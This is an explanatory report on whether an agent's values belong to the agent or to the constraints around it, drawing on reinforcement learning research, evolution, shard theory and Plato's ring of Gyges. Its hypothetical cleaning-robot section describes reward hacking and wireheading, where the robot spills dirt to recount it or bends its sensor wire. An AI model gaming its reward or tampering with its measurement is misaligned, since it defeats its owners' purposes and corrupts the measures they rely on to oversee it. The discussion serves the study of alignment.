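# How an agent's values depend on the constraints around it, and what happens when the constraints are removed

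## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is a system that chooses actions that tend to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People and animals are agents, and so, in a weaker sense, are chess programs and some robots. What an agent does depends partly on its goals and partly on what its environment allows. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives observations from, including other agents. An observer usually sees only the combined effect of the goals and the environment. For example, a dog that stays off the sofa may have no interest in it, or may have learned that its owner objects. The dog's behavior when the owner is out shows which explanation is right.

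In the dog's case, the constraint (the owner's presence) hides an aim the dog already had. But a constraint might instead help create an aim or hold it in place, so that removing the constraint changes or breaks the aim. Eli Tyre raises this possibility in a short note in *Eli's shortform feed* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Tyre suggests that an agent's values may lie partly in the constraints of its natural environment, or may arise from the interaction between the agent and those constraints. The note dates from 2020 or later, since Tyre looks back in it on the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

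One of Tyre's three examples is the generative adversarial network, a machine-learning design best known for making pictures. It trains two programs against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator earns a reward for images that the discriminator classifies as real. While the two are well matched, the generator can earn this reward only by making convincing pictures. If it becomes much stronger than the discriminator, it still earns the reward, but its pictures no longer have to be good.

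Tyre takes another example, about people, from a podcast interview with the journalist Sebastian Junger, whose book *Tribe* was the subject of a 2018 EconTalk episode. Junger holds that humans move back and forth between looking after themselves and sacrificing for their group, and that danger and scarcity push them towards the group. He told Big Think that people act better the worse their situation is. Tyre reports that someone who usually kept some distance from groups felt, as the pandemic broke out, like one node in a network passing along useful information. Modern societies have removed most of the scarcity and danger, so on Junger's account their members almost always put themselves first. If humans value a sense of belonging, then the hard conditions they had been struggling against were also giving them something they valued. The example would keep its structure even if Junger's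 empirical claim turned out to be false.

Tyre added the last example in a reply to the note and marked it as much less certain. Meditation and psychedelic drugs may loosen a person's psychological constraints, and some of that loosening may be repair. But someone who removed all their constraints might grow so relaxed that they become less and less of an agent.

### Two readings of a lifted constraint

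There are two ways to describe what happens in these cases, and Tyre is comfortable with neither.

On the obstacle reading, constraints limit how much an agent gets of what it wants, so removing them gives it more. The generator's value was getting images past the discriminator. With that constraint removed, every image gets through, so on this reading the generator is better off, and the bad images are a problem only for others.

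On the interaction reading, part of the value lay in the constraint, or in the interaction between the constraint and the agent. The generator valued good images, but half of that value was stored in its partner, so removing the partner also removes half of the generator's purpose. Tyre points out that someone who examined the generator alone might not be able to tell what system it had come from without looking at the force it was working against.

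Tyre's first reaction to the interaction reading is that it seems "a little stupid" and too Aristotelian, meaning roughly that it assigns things a proper purpose whether or not they aim at it. The worry is how far to take the reading. Evolution shaped human desires by favouring whatever led to surviving descendants. Biologically minded writers distinguish a fitness maximiser, which would aim at having descendants, from an adaptation executer, which acts on dispositions that used to have that effect. Humans seem to be adaptation executers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses the example of ice cream. Selection in an environment where sugar, salt and fat were scarce and important left people preferring a food that did not exist there. If the conditions that shaped a desire help determine what it is "really" for, it seems to follow that people really value descendants and are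 mistaken about the ice cream, which few people would accept about themselves.

The obstacle reading has its own awkward consequence. Someone could say that they only ever valued pleasant sensation, that evolution built them so that only a good life would deliver it, and that a device producing the sensation directly would set them free. Tyre notes that fully accepting the obstacle reading seems to mean accepting this argument too, and admits to being partial to something like it.

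The two readings also have different implications for anyone about to remove a constraint. Under the obstacle reading, removing it poses no risk to the agent, though it may to others. Under the interaction reading, it makes sense to find out first what the constraint was supplying. Tyre thinks the human case can in principle be solved this way, by working out what scarcity and the threat of death did for human community and then looking for conditions that do the same without many people having to die. Someone who holds the obstacle reading could also support that programme, provided people want community in the first place, so agreement on the programme would not settle whose value community was.

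The word "value" causes some of the trouble. In another note in the same feed, Tyre proposes that people mostly stop using the word because it covers too many things: ideals that stir strong feeling, a player's incentives in a formal game, the preferences that a person's choices reveal, experiences that someone likes for their own sake, the final goals that a person's other goals serve, and several more. Someone replies in the thread that definitions almost never match how people use a word, so conflicting definitions don't prove that its uses have nothing in common. But Tyre's own examples do shift between meanings. The generator has values only in the sense of a game player's incentives, while the people who miss their community have lost an experience they liked for its own sake.

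In this report, a value is something an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than only because of its circumstances. This definition leaves both readings open, because an agent can pursue something for its own sake but only while certain conditions last. A soldier's devotion to the others in the unit may be sincere and still fade within a year of coming home.

### How a machine comes to have an aim

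Artificial agents are useful for studying this question because their builders can write down what the agent was rewarded for, change one constraint and observe the effect. Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

Suppose a robot cleans floors. At each time step, it receives an observation consisting of a camera image, the state of its battery and a reading from a sensor in its suction tube. It then picks an action, such as driving forward, turning or switching on the suction. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, which we can think of as a function from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The action changes the environment a little, and the robot receives the next observation.

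A reward function scores what happened with a number. Suppose the robot earns one point for each gram of dirt that passes the sensor. What training tries to raise is the total over time, which researchers call the return. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, a common definition is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 points counts in full if it comes at once and for about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later.

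Training begins with a nearly random policy, and the robot tries various actions. When a run brings a higher return than usual, the training program adjusts the policy to make the actions in that run more likely. After a low return, it makes them less likely. After many thousands of runs, the robot cleans. The score only strengthens some tendencies at the expense of others, and it doesn't include instructions or reasons for the robot to follow.

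The robot's goal after training may not be to earn points. In many systems, the designers switch learning off before putting the robot to work, and from then on it runs on its policy alone, with no reward function. It then pursues its learned goal, which might be points, dirt, or something that merely went along with dirt in training. If these goals all led to the same behaviour, the designers can't tell from the score alone which one the robot learned.

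The owner wants clean floors. This is the true objective, which is what counts as success for the designer or the process that shaped the agent. Grams past the sensor are a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that designers use because "clean" is hard to measure. Suppose there are ten grams of dirt on the floor and the robot has no way to open its own dust bag. Then every gram collected is a gram off the floor, and the robot can reach the best possible score of ten only by cleaning everything. The proxy and the true objective agree exactly because the robot can't open the bag, but this constraint is not part of the reward function.

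For animals, the counterpart of the true objective is reproductive success, because that is what natural selection favors. "True" here describes the role of reproductive success in selection, not what the animal values or ought to value. Confusing the two leads back to the ice-cream problem.

### Five kinds of constraint

In this report, a constraint is anything that limits what an agent can do or get. The division in the table below is a working one, not an established classification.

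| Kind | What limits the agent | Example | How the limit goes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed option | An action is unavailable | A locked door | Someone unlocks it |
| Limited ability | The action is available, but the agent can't find it or carry it out | A chess player who overlooks a winning sequence | The agent learns, or gets better tools |
| Opponent | Another agent gains when this one loses | A predator; the discriminator | The opponent weakens, leaves or falls behind |
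| Need | The agent must keep obtaining something in order to carry on | Food; battery charge | The supply becomes secure |
| Training conditions | The agent learned from a limited range of situations and feedback | A robot trained in a single building | The agent meets new situations, or the feedback stops |

The kinds partly overlap. A dust bag that stays shut because the latch is strong is much the same case as one that stays shut because the robot is weak. The discriminator is both the generator's opponent and part of its training conditions. It makes little difference to the quality of the pictures whether the generator grew stronger or the discriminator weaker.

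There are still reasons to distinguish these kinds of constraint. An opponent can adapt, unlike a locked door. In a generative adversarial network, for example, a discriminator that is still training can learn to detect a trick the generator has found. Needs motivate an agent as well as constrain it. Hunger limits how an animal can spend its day and also gives it a reason to act. Training conditions can affect an agent after they are gone. A robot that learned in one building is no longer constrained by that building once it moves to another, but it still carries the effects of having learned there.

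### One robot, four outcomes

The cleaning robot can go wrong in several ways once a constraint is removed, and these need different fixes, though the last may not be a failure. People often describe them all as the machine "gaming" its instructions.

Suppose first that the robot discovers, while it is still learning, that driving hard into a doorstep makes the bag burst open. It collects ten grams, spills them, and collects them again. After ten rounds it has 100 points, where a robot that didn't spill its dirt would have ten, and the floor has been dirty for much of the afternoon. Scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that fails the true one is called reward hacking. A more accurate sensor would not help, because every gram the sensor counted was real dirt passing through the tube. The owner needs either a stronger bag or a different score, such as one based on how clean the floor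 is at the end of the day.

Now suppose the robot leaves the bag alone but finds that it can bend a wire to make the sensor register a steady stream of dirt. It then earns points with the suction off. This is wireheading, a kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the reward signal or its measurement. The name comes from the idea of a wire that directly stimulates the brain's pleasure centres. Protecting the sensor does help here, but changing the score may not, because the robot could also tamper with a camera used to judge the floor.

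Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a learned goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the building where the robot trained, dirt always lay in the doorways, where people wiped their shoes, so the robot learned to go to doorways. Its owner then moves it to a building where the dirt collects under the desks. The robot is now out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those it met in training. It still drives smoothly from doorway to doorway, avoids the furniture and recharges on time, but it picks up almost nothing. If it got lost and bumped into walls, that would be a loss of skill rather than goal misgeneralisation. Its low score also distinguishes this case from reward hacking, where the score is high even though the floor is dirty. Even a flawless reward function would not have prevented the failure,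 because in the old building a robot that sought doorways would have earned the same points as one that sought dirt. Training in more varied buildings might have revealed the difference.

In the remaining case, the tenants have moved out, the building no longer gets dirty, and the robot stands idle. Loss of agency is a decline in an agent's pursuit of outcomes, or in its control over them, and the robot now pursues nothing. If it would still clean up spilled flour, it is only dormant. The loss may go deeper if learning stayed switched on all winter, with a small penalty for using the battery and no dirt to earn points from. Training would then have favoured standing still, and the robot may have unlearned how to clean, in which case it would ignore the flour.

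The owner has no complaint until somebody spills the flour, because the floor is clean and the true objective required nothing more. Tyre's over-relaxed person is harder to judge, because a person has no owner whose purposes could settle whether anything has gone wrong, and that person may no longer mind.

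## How the environment and an agent's own limits shape what it wants

The owner of the cleaning robot picked its reward function by hand: one point per gram of dirt. The owner could instead try thousands of reward functions, train a robot on each, and keep the function whose robot left the cleanest floors. That function might reward something besides dirt. A robot with a weak camera, for example, might clean better if it also earned points for entering rooms it hadn't visited lately. Its preference for those rooms would come from its weak camera and the way dirt settles in that building, not from any preference of the owner's.

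In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) made this idea precise. They had animals in mind, with natural selection in the role of the owner.

### A search over reward functions

Their framework starts with a learner, A, which includes the agent's senses, memory, learning algorithm and everything else about it except its reward function. A probability distribution, P, gives the chance of each environment the learner might be born into. A fitness function, F, takes the complete record of a lifetime, h, and returns a single number, such as how many meals the agent ate.

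To try out a candidate reward function r, a researcher draws an environment E from P, lets the learner live there with r as its only reward, and scores the record of its life with F. Many repetitions give an average score for r. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest expected score:

r\* = arg max over r of 𝔼[E ∼ P] 𝔼[h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩] F(h)

⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the life of learner A with reward r in environment E. The inner expectation averages over chance events within a life, and the outer one averages over environments.

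The researcher searches across many lives for a reward function whose learners end up fit. Within each life, the learner searches for behaviour that earns reward under the function being tested. The learner never receives the fitness measure F, which serves as the true objective.

The candidates always include a fitness-based reward, which the agent receives exactly when fitness rises, so the best candidate can't do worse than that one. It may do much better, because the learner is imperfect and can learn things from a reward on the way to a meal that it would learn too slowly, or not at all, from the meal alone.

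In the first experiment of the 2009 paper, food lay in one corner of a small grid and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every time step the agent wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, and 0.04 points per step gave the best results. Some other reward functions gave so much reward for not being thirsty that the agents drank plenty and ate too little.

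Disliking thirst helps an agent only because it can't eat while thirsty. If the rules changed so that thirsty agents could eat, trips to the water would no longer increase its fitness, but an agent with the old reward function would still have a reason to make them.

### Boxes that are worth opening

A 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reported two experiments. In the first, two boxes sat in corners of a six-by-six grid. Their positions varied from one life to the next, so the agent had to learn them again in each life. A closed box always held food. When the agent opened it, the box stood half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or lose the food. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals.

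The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions in each of two versions of the experiment. The rewards could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location. In the first version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, while in the second, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best rewards were as follows.

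| Agent's situation | Food throughout life | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

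In both versions, a hungry agent's reward improves when it opens a box, even if it gets nothing to eat. When food was available from the start, opening a box earned a positive reward. When food came late, opening a box only reduced the penalty for being hungry, but that kept the agent playing with empty boxes for half its life. By the time food arrived, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then. The exact figures are only a rough guide because the search tried only selected values.

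With the best reward, the agent also learned to run back and forth between the boxes, though nobody had programmed it to, because the walk usually took less time than waiting for one box to close. Agents with the fitness-based reward tended to stay beside a single box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat.

### A bird that can't see the worm

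The other 2010 experiment used a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. The agent, drawn as a bird, looks for a worm at the end of one corridor. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird can't see the worm until it stands on the same square, and it plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it has no record of which corridors it has already checked. Once it has eaten somewhere, its model of the world predicts food there again, and with a fitness-based reward it gets stuck. Over 10,000 steps, such birds ate about one worm on average, while birds that moved at random ate about 60.

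The search could add a reward for taking an action the bird had not recently taken from the same square. This bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. With the best mixture of the two rewards, birds averaged 409 worms. The bonus never runs out, so the bird keeps exploring all its life, which it must do because the worm keeps moving.

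Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the same grid to study how such a reward depends on the agent's limits. They separated the designer's reward, which scores the agent, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to earn. In their first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. For each planning depth, they searched for the best internal reward, again built from eating and recency.

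If the worm is out of planning range, a bird with the designer's reward has no reason to prefer one action over another, so it picks one at random. The recency bonus makes the bird search systematically until the worm comes within range. At planning depth 0 the bonus can't help, since the bird doesn't plan at all. At depth 8 the bird can plan a route to the worm from anywhere, so the designer's reward is already as good as any. At depths in between, the bonus helps, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning would.

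The next experiment hid the worm again, this time with runs of 200,000 steps.

| Bird | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded | n/a | n/a | 0.1153 |

The unbounded bird remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal. A bird given the designer's reward gets fewer than two worms in a whole run, while one given the best internal reward gets nearly 15,000. Although the designer cares only about worms, that best reward puts more than six times as much weight on novelty as on eating.

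A limit can produce an aversion too. In another grid, the bird had to pass a dark room in which it couldn't tell two squares apart. With the designer's reward, it kept walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best internal reward heavily penalised places where the bird's predictions had been wrong. With that reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. In the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) likens this kind of motive to anxiety. A bird with a better sense of location wouldn't need it and could walk straight through the room.

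Sorg and colleagues conjectured that the advantage of giving an agent its own goals vanishes as its limits are lifted. Sorg later pointed out that this follows from the definitions when the agent has no limits at all, because an unlimited agent with the designer's reward already does as well by the designer's standard as anything could. How the advantage changes when limits are only partly lifted has to be found by experiment. In the planning experiment it was largest at middling depths, but that experiment used one very small grid. In a different task, swinging a jointed arm upwards, Sorg and colleagues gave the agent increasingly detailed information about the arm's position, and the internal reward helped at every level of detail except the coarsest. Even with the most detailed information, that agent was still limited by its slow learning algorithm.

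### When the limit goes and the reward stays

The search found a new internal reward for every planning depth, so it doesn't show what a far-sighted bird would do if it kept the reward that suited a short-sighted one.

Suppose the bird with the hidden worm could suddenly see the whole grid and plan without limit, but kept its weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. At the unbounded bird's rate of 0.1153 worms per step, eating would earn it about 0.017 points per step. An action it last took ten steps ago earns 0.890 points for recency, and one from forty steps ago earns 0.964, which is 0.074 more. The bird could probably earn more by spreading its moves over everything the grid allows, including bumping into walls, than by heading straight for the worms. It would then use its new abilities to seek novelty, which had been a means of finding food. This is a rough inference from the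 published weights, and none of these experiments tests it.

Sorg's thesis comes closer to a test. Its agent lives in a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 points to the designer and a fish 1, but to catch a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. The limit is the length of the agent's life, which Sorg varied from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

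In lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward function for such a life gives a high reward for eating worms and a large penalty for eating fish, even though the designer values fish more than worms. At 26,000 steps, the best reward function instead gives a high reward for eating fish and a penalty for eating worms, which the agent needs as bait. The length at which this switch happens also depends on how often the agent acts at random. The more often it does, the more likely it is to eat the worm before it can fish with it, and the longer its life must be before fishing is worth learning.

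Sorg also compared how much agents earned over time with the reward functions from either side of the switch. The agent with the 25,000-step reward soon found the worms and stayed there, earning 0.04 points per step. The other earned little at first but overtook it by about step 26,000. So an agent that gets a longer life but keeps its old reward has time to fish but is strongly averse to fishing. Sorg didn't design this comparison to test what happens when a limit is lifted, but it shows that fairly directly.

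Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested how agents respond to a new option. A computer search built reward functions out of four simple drives: to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close (toggle) a door or box. The chosen function rewarded the first pickup, drop and toggle of each attempt, which suited training tasks that each involved one key and one door. On one of those tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 0.829. Metoyer then retrained agents with the same reward after adding a button that freely satisfied every drive, and the average fell to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents without any added drives had achieved.

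Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 per cent of steps, less often than the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so constant button-pressing poorly explains the result. Their overall behaviour also stayed close to random. The drives may have worked by directing the agent towards keys and doors, and stopped doing so once it could satisfy them anywhere. The result comes from a single-author preprint on one small task. The agents also had the button from the start of training, so the result doesn't show what an experienced agent would do on discovering it.

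An agent's old reward can still work after the agent or its environment changes. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) found that learned reward functions still worked for agents with different actions or a different learning algorithm, while attempts to transfer the policy failed. The reward tuned to the dark room also worked well in a grid where a fan blew the bird off course, because in both places the bird needed to avoid what it couldn't predict. The old reward seems more likely to cause trouble when the change removes the reason it was useful.

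### Fitness maximisers and adaptation executers

There is old evidence that animals have built-in rewards of this indirect kind. Evolution seems to have made exploring rewarding in itself. Singh and colleagues recount that, under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. They also report that monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window, and that children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring leads to food. These findings don't fit the psychologist Clark Hull's view that all motivation comes from needs such as hunger, thirst and pain, or from learned associations with them.

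Singh and colleagues go further and put food and sex on the same scale as play. They treat all three as predictors of reproductive success that differ only in how directly they lead to it. This helps clarify the distinction between fitness maximisers and adaptation executers, which the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made well known. Only a fitness maximiser, which aims at having descendants, would change its behaviour as soon as circumstances changed which behaviour produced them. The two can be hard to tell apart while the environment stays the same. Reliable contraception reveals the difference, because a fitness maximiser with plenty of food would not use it to stay childless, and many people do.

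The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that selection builds executers, rather than agents that simply want descendants, because agents have limited knowledge. A plain desire for descendants would work best in an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world. No animal does, so selection favors animals that value intermediate things such as eating and sex. Sorg uses Samuelson and Swinkels's example of the fear of snakes. Many people stay afraid of a particular snake even after someone tells them it is harmless. People are poor at telling snakes apart and may die if they learn by trial, so a general fear was safer.

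This applies the conjecture about unlimited agents to animals. Some human desires may never have been the best available. The experiments searched exhaustively or nearly so through a small set of candidates, whereas natural selection works with whatever variation turns up, and some desires may be side effects. People also won't necessarily lose their fear of snakes as they learn more biology, because an individual's knowledge can grow within a few years, but selection needs generations to change the reward system.

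### Values formed within a lifetime

Natural selection can produce a taste for sweetness, but a fondness for a particular café has to come from experience. The classical explanation is secondary reinforcement, in which something that regularly precedes a built-in reward becomes rewarding too. As Singh and colleagues note, a reward learned this way loses its force unless the built-in one follows it often enough, while the drive to explore persists without such reinforcement. So some learned values last only as long as the environment keeps supporting them.

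Shard theory gives learning a larger role. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), an essay on LessWrong. Their standard example is a baby who happens to drink some juice. The sugar triggers a reward signal in the brain, which strengthens whatever processing led to it. At first, that processing may do no more than make the baby grab a juice pouch within reach. As the child learns more about the world, the same processing can lead it to the fridge, or to a parent who might fetch some juice. Pope and Turner use the word "shard" for a set of influences on decisions that grew out of similar past rewards and becomes active in particular situations. A person has many shards, and decisions come from a process like bargaining among them. On this view, people end up wanting things like juice or friends rather than the reward signal that produced those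 desires.

In shard theory, values depend heavily on what a young learner could reach and do. A baby's first shards, the learned influences on its decisions, form around juice pouches because it can't yet plan a trip to a shop. But values can outlast those conditions, since adults who care about something can avoid experiences that would train them to stop caring.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that the theory leaves too little to genes. Twin and adoption studies find that many attitudes and preferences are substantially heritable, which would be surprising if values grow from rewards in a brain that starts out nearly blank. A defender can reply that genes may act through the reward system and the speed of learning, since heritability figures don't show how genes have their effect. Still, substantial heritability makes it harder to trace a given value to a particular upbringing.

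Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, raised a different doubt the same year. Turner had sketched a way to train an artificial agent to care about diamonds, and expected its diamond shard to survive as the agent grew more capable. Soares thought an agent clever enough to examine and reorganise its own thinking might resolve its competing shards into something quite unlike the original. Both positions rest mainly on plausibility. The experiments with birds and worms don't help decide between them, because those agents could not alter their own reward functions.

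### Will competition go on shaping values?

If competition and scarcity shaped what agents want, what their descendants want may depend on whether the competition continues. The economist Robin Hanson, in *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), expects it to continue. He regards the present as a brief exception in which wealth has grown faster than population, so people can hold beliefs and keep habits that do nothing for their survival or reproduction. In the long run, he thinks, competition will return their descendants to living near subsistence and to behaviour adapted to it.

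In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that competition might favour agents that give up leisure, art and perhaps even consciousness to produce more. He suggested that only a single power at the top, able to restrain the competitors, could reliably prevent this. If such a power formed, selection could stop shaping values, and whatever the power protected might last indefinitely.

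Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, disputed a step that both arguments need. His 2012 essay *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder Than Just Spreading* points out that an agent with long-term aims can see that it must compete now to get what it wants later. It would then compete as hard as a rival that valued only expansion. In the terms of the optimal reward framework, F(h) would be the same for both values, so selection would favor neither. This fits the idea that separate goals matter most for limited agents. A bird that can't plan needs the right desires to find the worm, but an agent that plans well enough can find it with many different desires.

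The argument requires agents to postpone nearly everything they enjoy. Suppose two lineages start out equal, but one grows 1 per cent less per generation because it devotes a little of its resources to music. After 500 generations, it is less than a hundredth the size of the other. Shulman's patient agents avoid this by putting off music until the competition ends. If new rivals never stop appearing, the competition never ends, and a lineage that has lost its taste for music is at no disadvantage.

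## Whether a value belongs to the agent or to its constraint

Moral philosophers have long asked whether good conduct comes from a person or from the pressures on that person. In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon presents to Socrates the view that people are just only because they can't get away with injustice. On this view, doing wrong benefits whoever does it, but suffering wrong harms a person more than doing wrong benefits them. People who have experienced both, and can't do wrong without also suffering it, agree not to wrong each other and call this agreement justice.

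Glaucon supports this with the story of the ring of Gyges in *The Republic*. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, then seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines a just man and an unjust man who each have such a ring. He predicts that both would steal and kill as they pleased, and concludes that the just man was never just by choice. Glaucon puts the case as strongly as he can so that Socrates will answer it, and Socrates eventually replies that justice is good for the soul with or without the ring.

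Glaucon's conclusion doesn't follow even if his prediction is right. A just man who steals on his first evening with the ring had probably wanted to all along. One who holds out for ten years and then starts stealing may have had a real concern for justice that depended on living among people who could see him. The two cases are alike only on the obstacle reading, which holds that a constraint merely limits how much an agent gets of what it wants. Besides removing the risk of punishment, the ring gives its wearer a power that nobody around him has, and that power may itself change him.

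Glaucon also proposes the opposite test. He would give a perfectly just man a reputation for injustice, so that his honesty brought him only punishment, and see whether he stayed honest. The ring shows whether a man stays just when he could get away with injustice, and this test also shows how much he would give up to stay just.

### A limit and a concern can lead to the same choice

Nobody could have settled the matter by watching the shepherd before he found the ring, as a, simple example shows. Ana runs a fishing boat and cares only about profit. If she lands x tonnes a day, her profit in hundreds of euros is 10x − x², because each extra tonne lowers the price she gets. She would earn the most, 25, by landing 5 tonnes. But her harbour has a quota of 3 tonnes, so she lands 3 and earns 21.

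Ben faces the same prices in a harbour with no quota. He minds taking fish from a shrinking stock about as much as he would mind losing 4 per tonne. He therefore maximises 10x − x² − 4x, or 6x − x², which is highest at x = 3. Anyone comparing their landings would see that both land 3 tonnes a day.

Ana maximises r(x) while keeping c(x) at or below a cap b, and Ben maximises r(x) − λc(x) with no cap. Here r(x) = 10x − x², c(x) = x, b = 3 and λ = 4. At 3 tonnes, Ana's profit rises at a rate of 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 per extra tonne, so a penalty of 4 per tonne exactly cancels the gain from catching more, and Ben also chooses 3 tonnes. Economists call this number the shadow price of the quota because it is also what Ana would gain per tonne if the quota were slightly larger.

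If the quota rises to 5, Ana lands 5 tonnes. Ben still lands 3, and would do so even if Ana's new quota applied to him. For him to keep matching her catch, his concern for the stock would have to fall to 2 per tonne at a quota of 4, and to zero at a quota of 5.

A penalty in the formula doesn't have to stand for a concern, though. Carla, in another harbour, cares only about profit but pays a levy of 4 per tonne. She solves the same equation as Ben and also lands 3 tonnes.

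### When a penalty can stand in for a cap

Not every cap has a matching penalty. When the agent chooses a single quantity, a matching penalty exists if r is concave (each extra unit adds no more to r than the one before), c is convex (each extra unit adds at least as much to c as the one before), and some available choice stays strictly below the cap (Slater's condition).

The match can fail when large catches pay disproportionately well. Suppose that a catch of x tonnes earns a profit of x² and that the boat holds at most 5 tonnes. Under a cap of 3 tonnes, the best catch is 3, but no penalty per tonne would make a skipper choose 3. If the penalty is below 5, she does best by filling the boat, and if it is above 5, by staying in harbour. At exactly 5 the two tie, and both beat a catch of 3.

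The match returns if the cap applies only to the average catch and the skipper can choose at random between plans. If she fills the boat on 60 per cent of days and stays in harbour on the rest, she averages 3 tonnes and earns 15 a day, compared with 9 if she lands 3 tonnes every day. With a penalty of 5 per tonne, a skipper is indifferent between filling the boat and staying in harbour, so this mixture is one of her best plans.

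Reinforcement learning problems often have this averaged form, because the agent chooses a policy, possibly a random one, and the cap limits its expected total cost. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the conditions, which come from earlier work by Paternain and colleagues: rewards and costs must be bounded, and Slater's condition must hold. The best score under the cap then equals

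min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of J(π, r − λc) + λε ]

where ε is the cap and J(π, r − λc) is the expected discounted total that policy π earns when each step pays its reward minus λ times its cost.

This is an equality between scores, so the two agents may still behave differently. With a penalty of 5, the skipper would score just as well by filling her boat every day, which breaks the cap. Slater's condition also fails for an absolute prohibition, where costs are never negative and the cap is zero, because no policy can stay strictly below the cap. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty still enforces the prohibition, but how large it must be depends on what the agent could gain by breaking the rule.

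### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many reward functions fit the same policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, because it makes every policy optimal. They addressed this by preferring a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

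Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent should do. Observing the agent under more varied conditions can remove some of the rest. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose at random but favour better actions in a known way. They showed that an observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to an added constant, after seeing it act in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. Perfect information about its behaviour in one environment, with one discount factor, is not enough.

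But this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly can conclude only that p(R) = π.

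We can't infer anything about R from that, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. A shepherd who never steals may value honesty and act on it competently, long to steal but always do the opposite of what he wants, or want nothing and act by reflex. All three descriptions predict the same conduct in every situation, so giving him the ring wouldn't help us tell which is true either.

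Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest description favours silly answers, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the reward and the planner. For example, a description can give the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and a planner that picks the largest immediate reward. That takes hardly more code than the policy itself, and no description that reproduces the policy can be much shorter. A sensible account of the person's aims, errors and lapses would be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives a description of about the same length, in which the person wants exactly the opposite. The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account was very short, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on an informal idea of a reasonable language.

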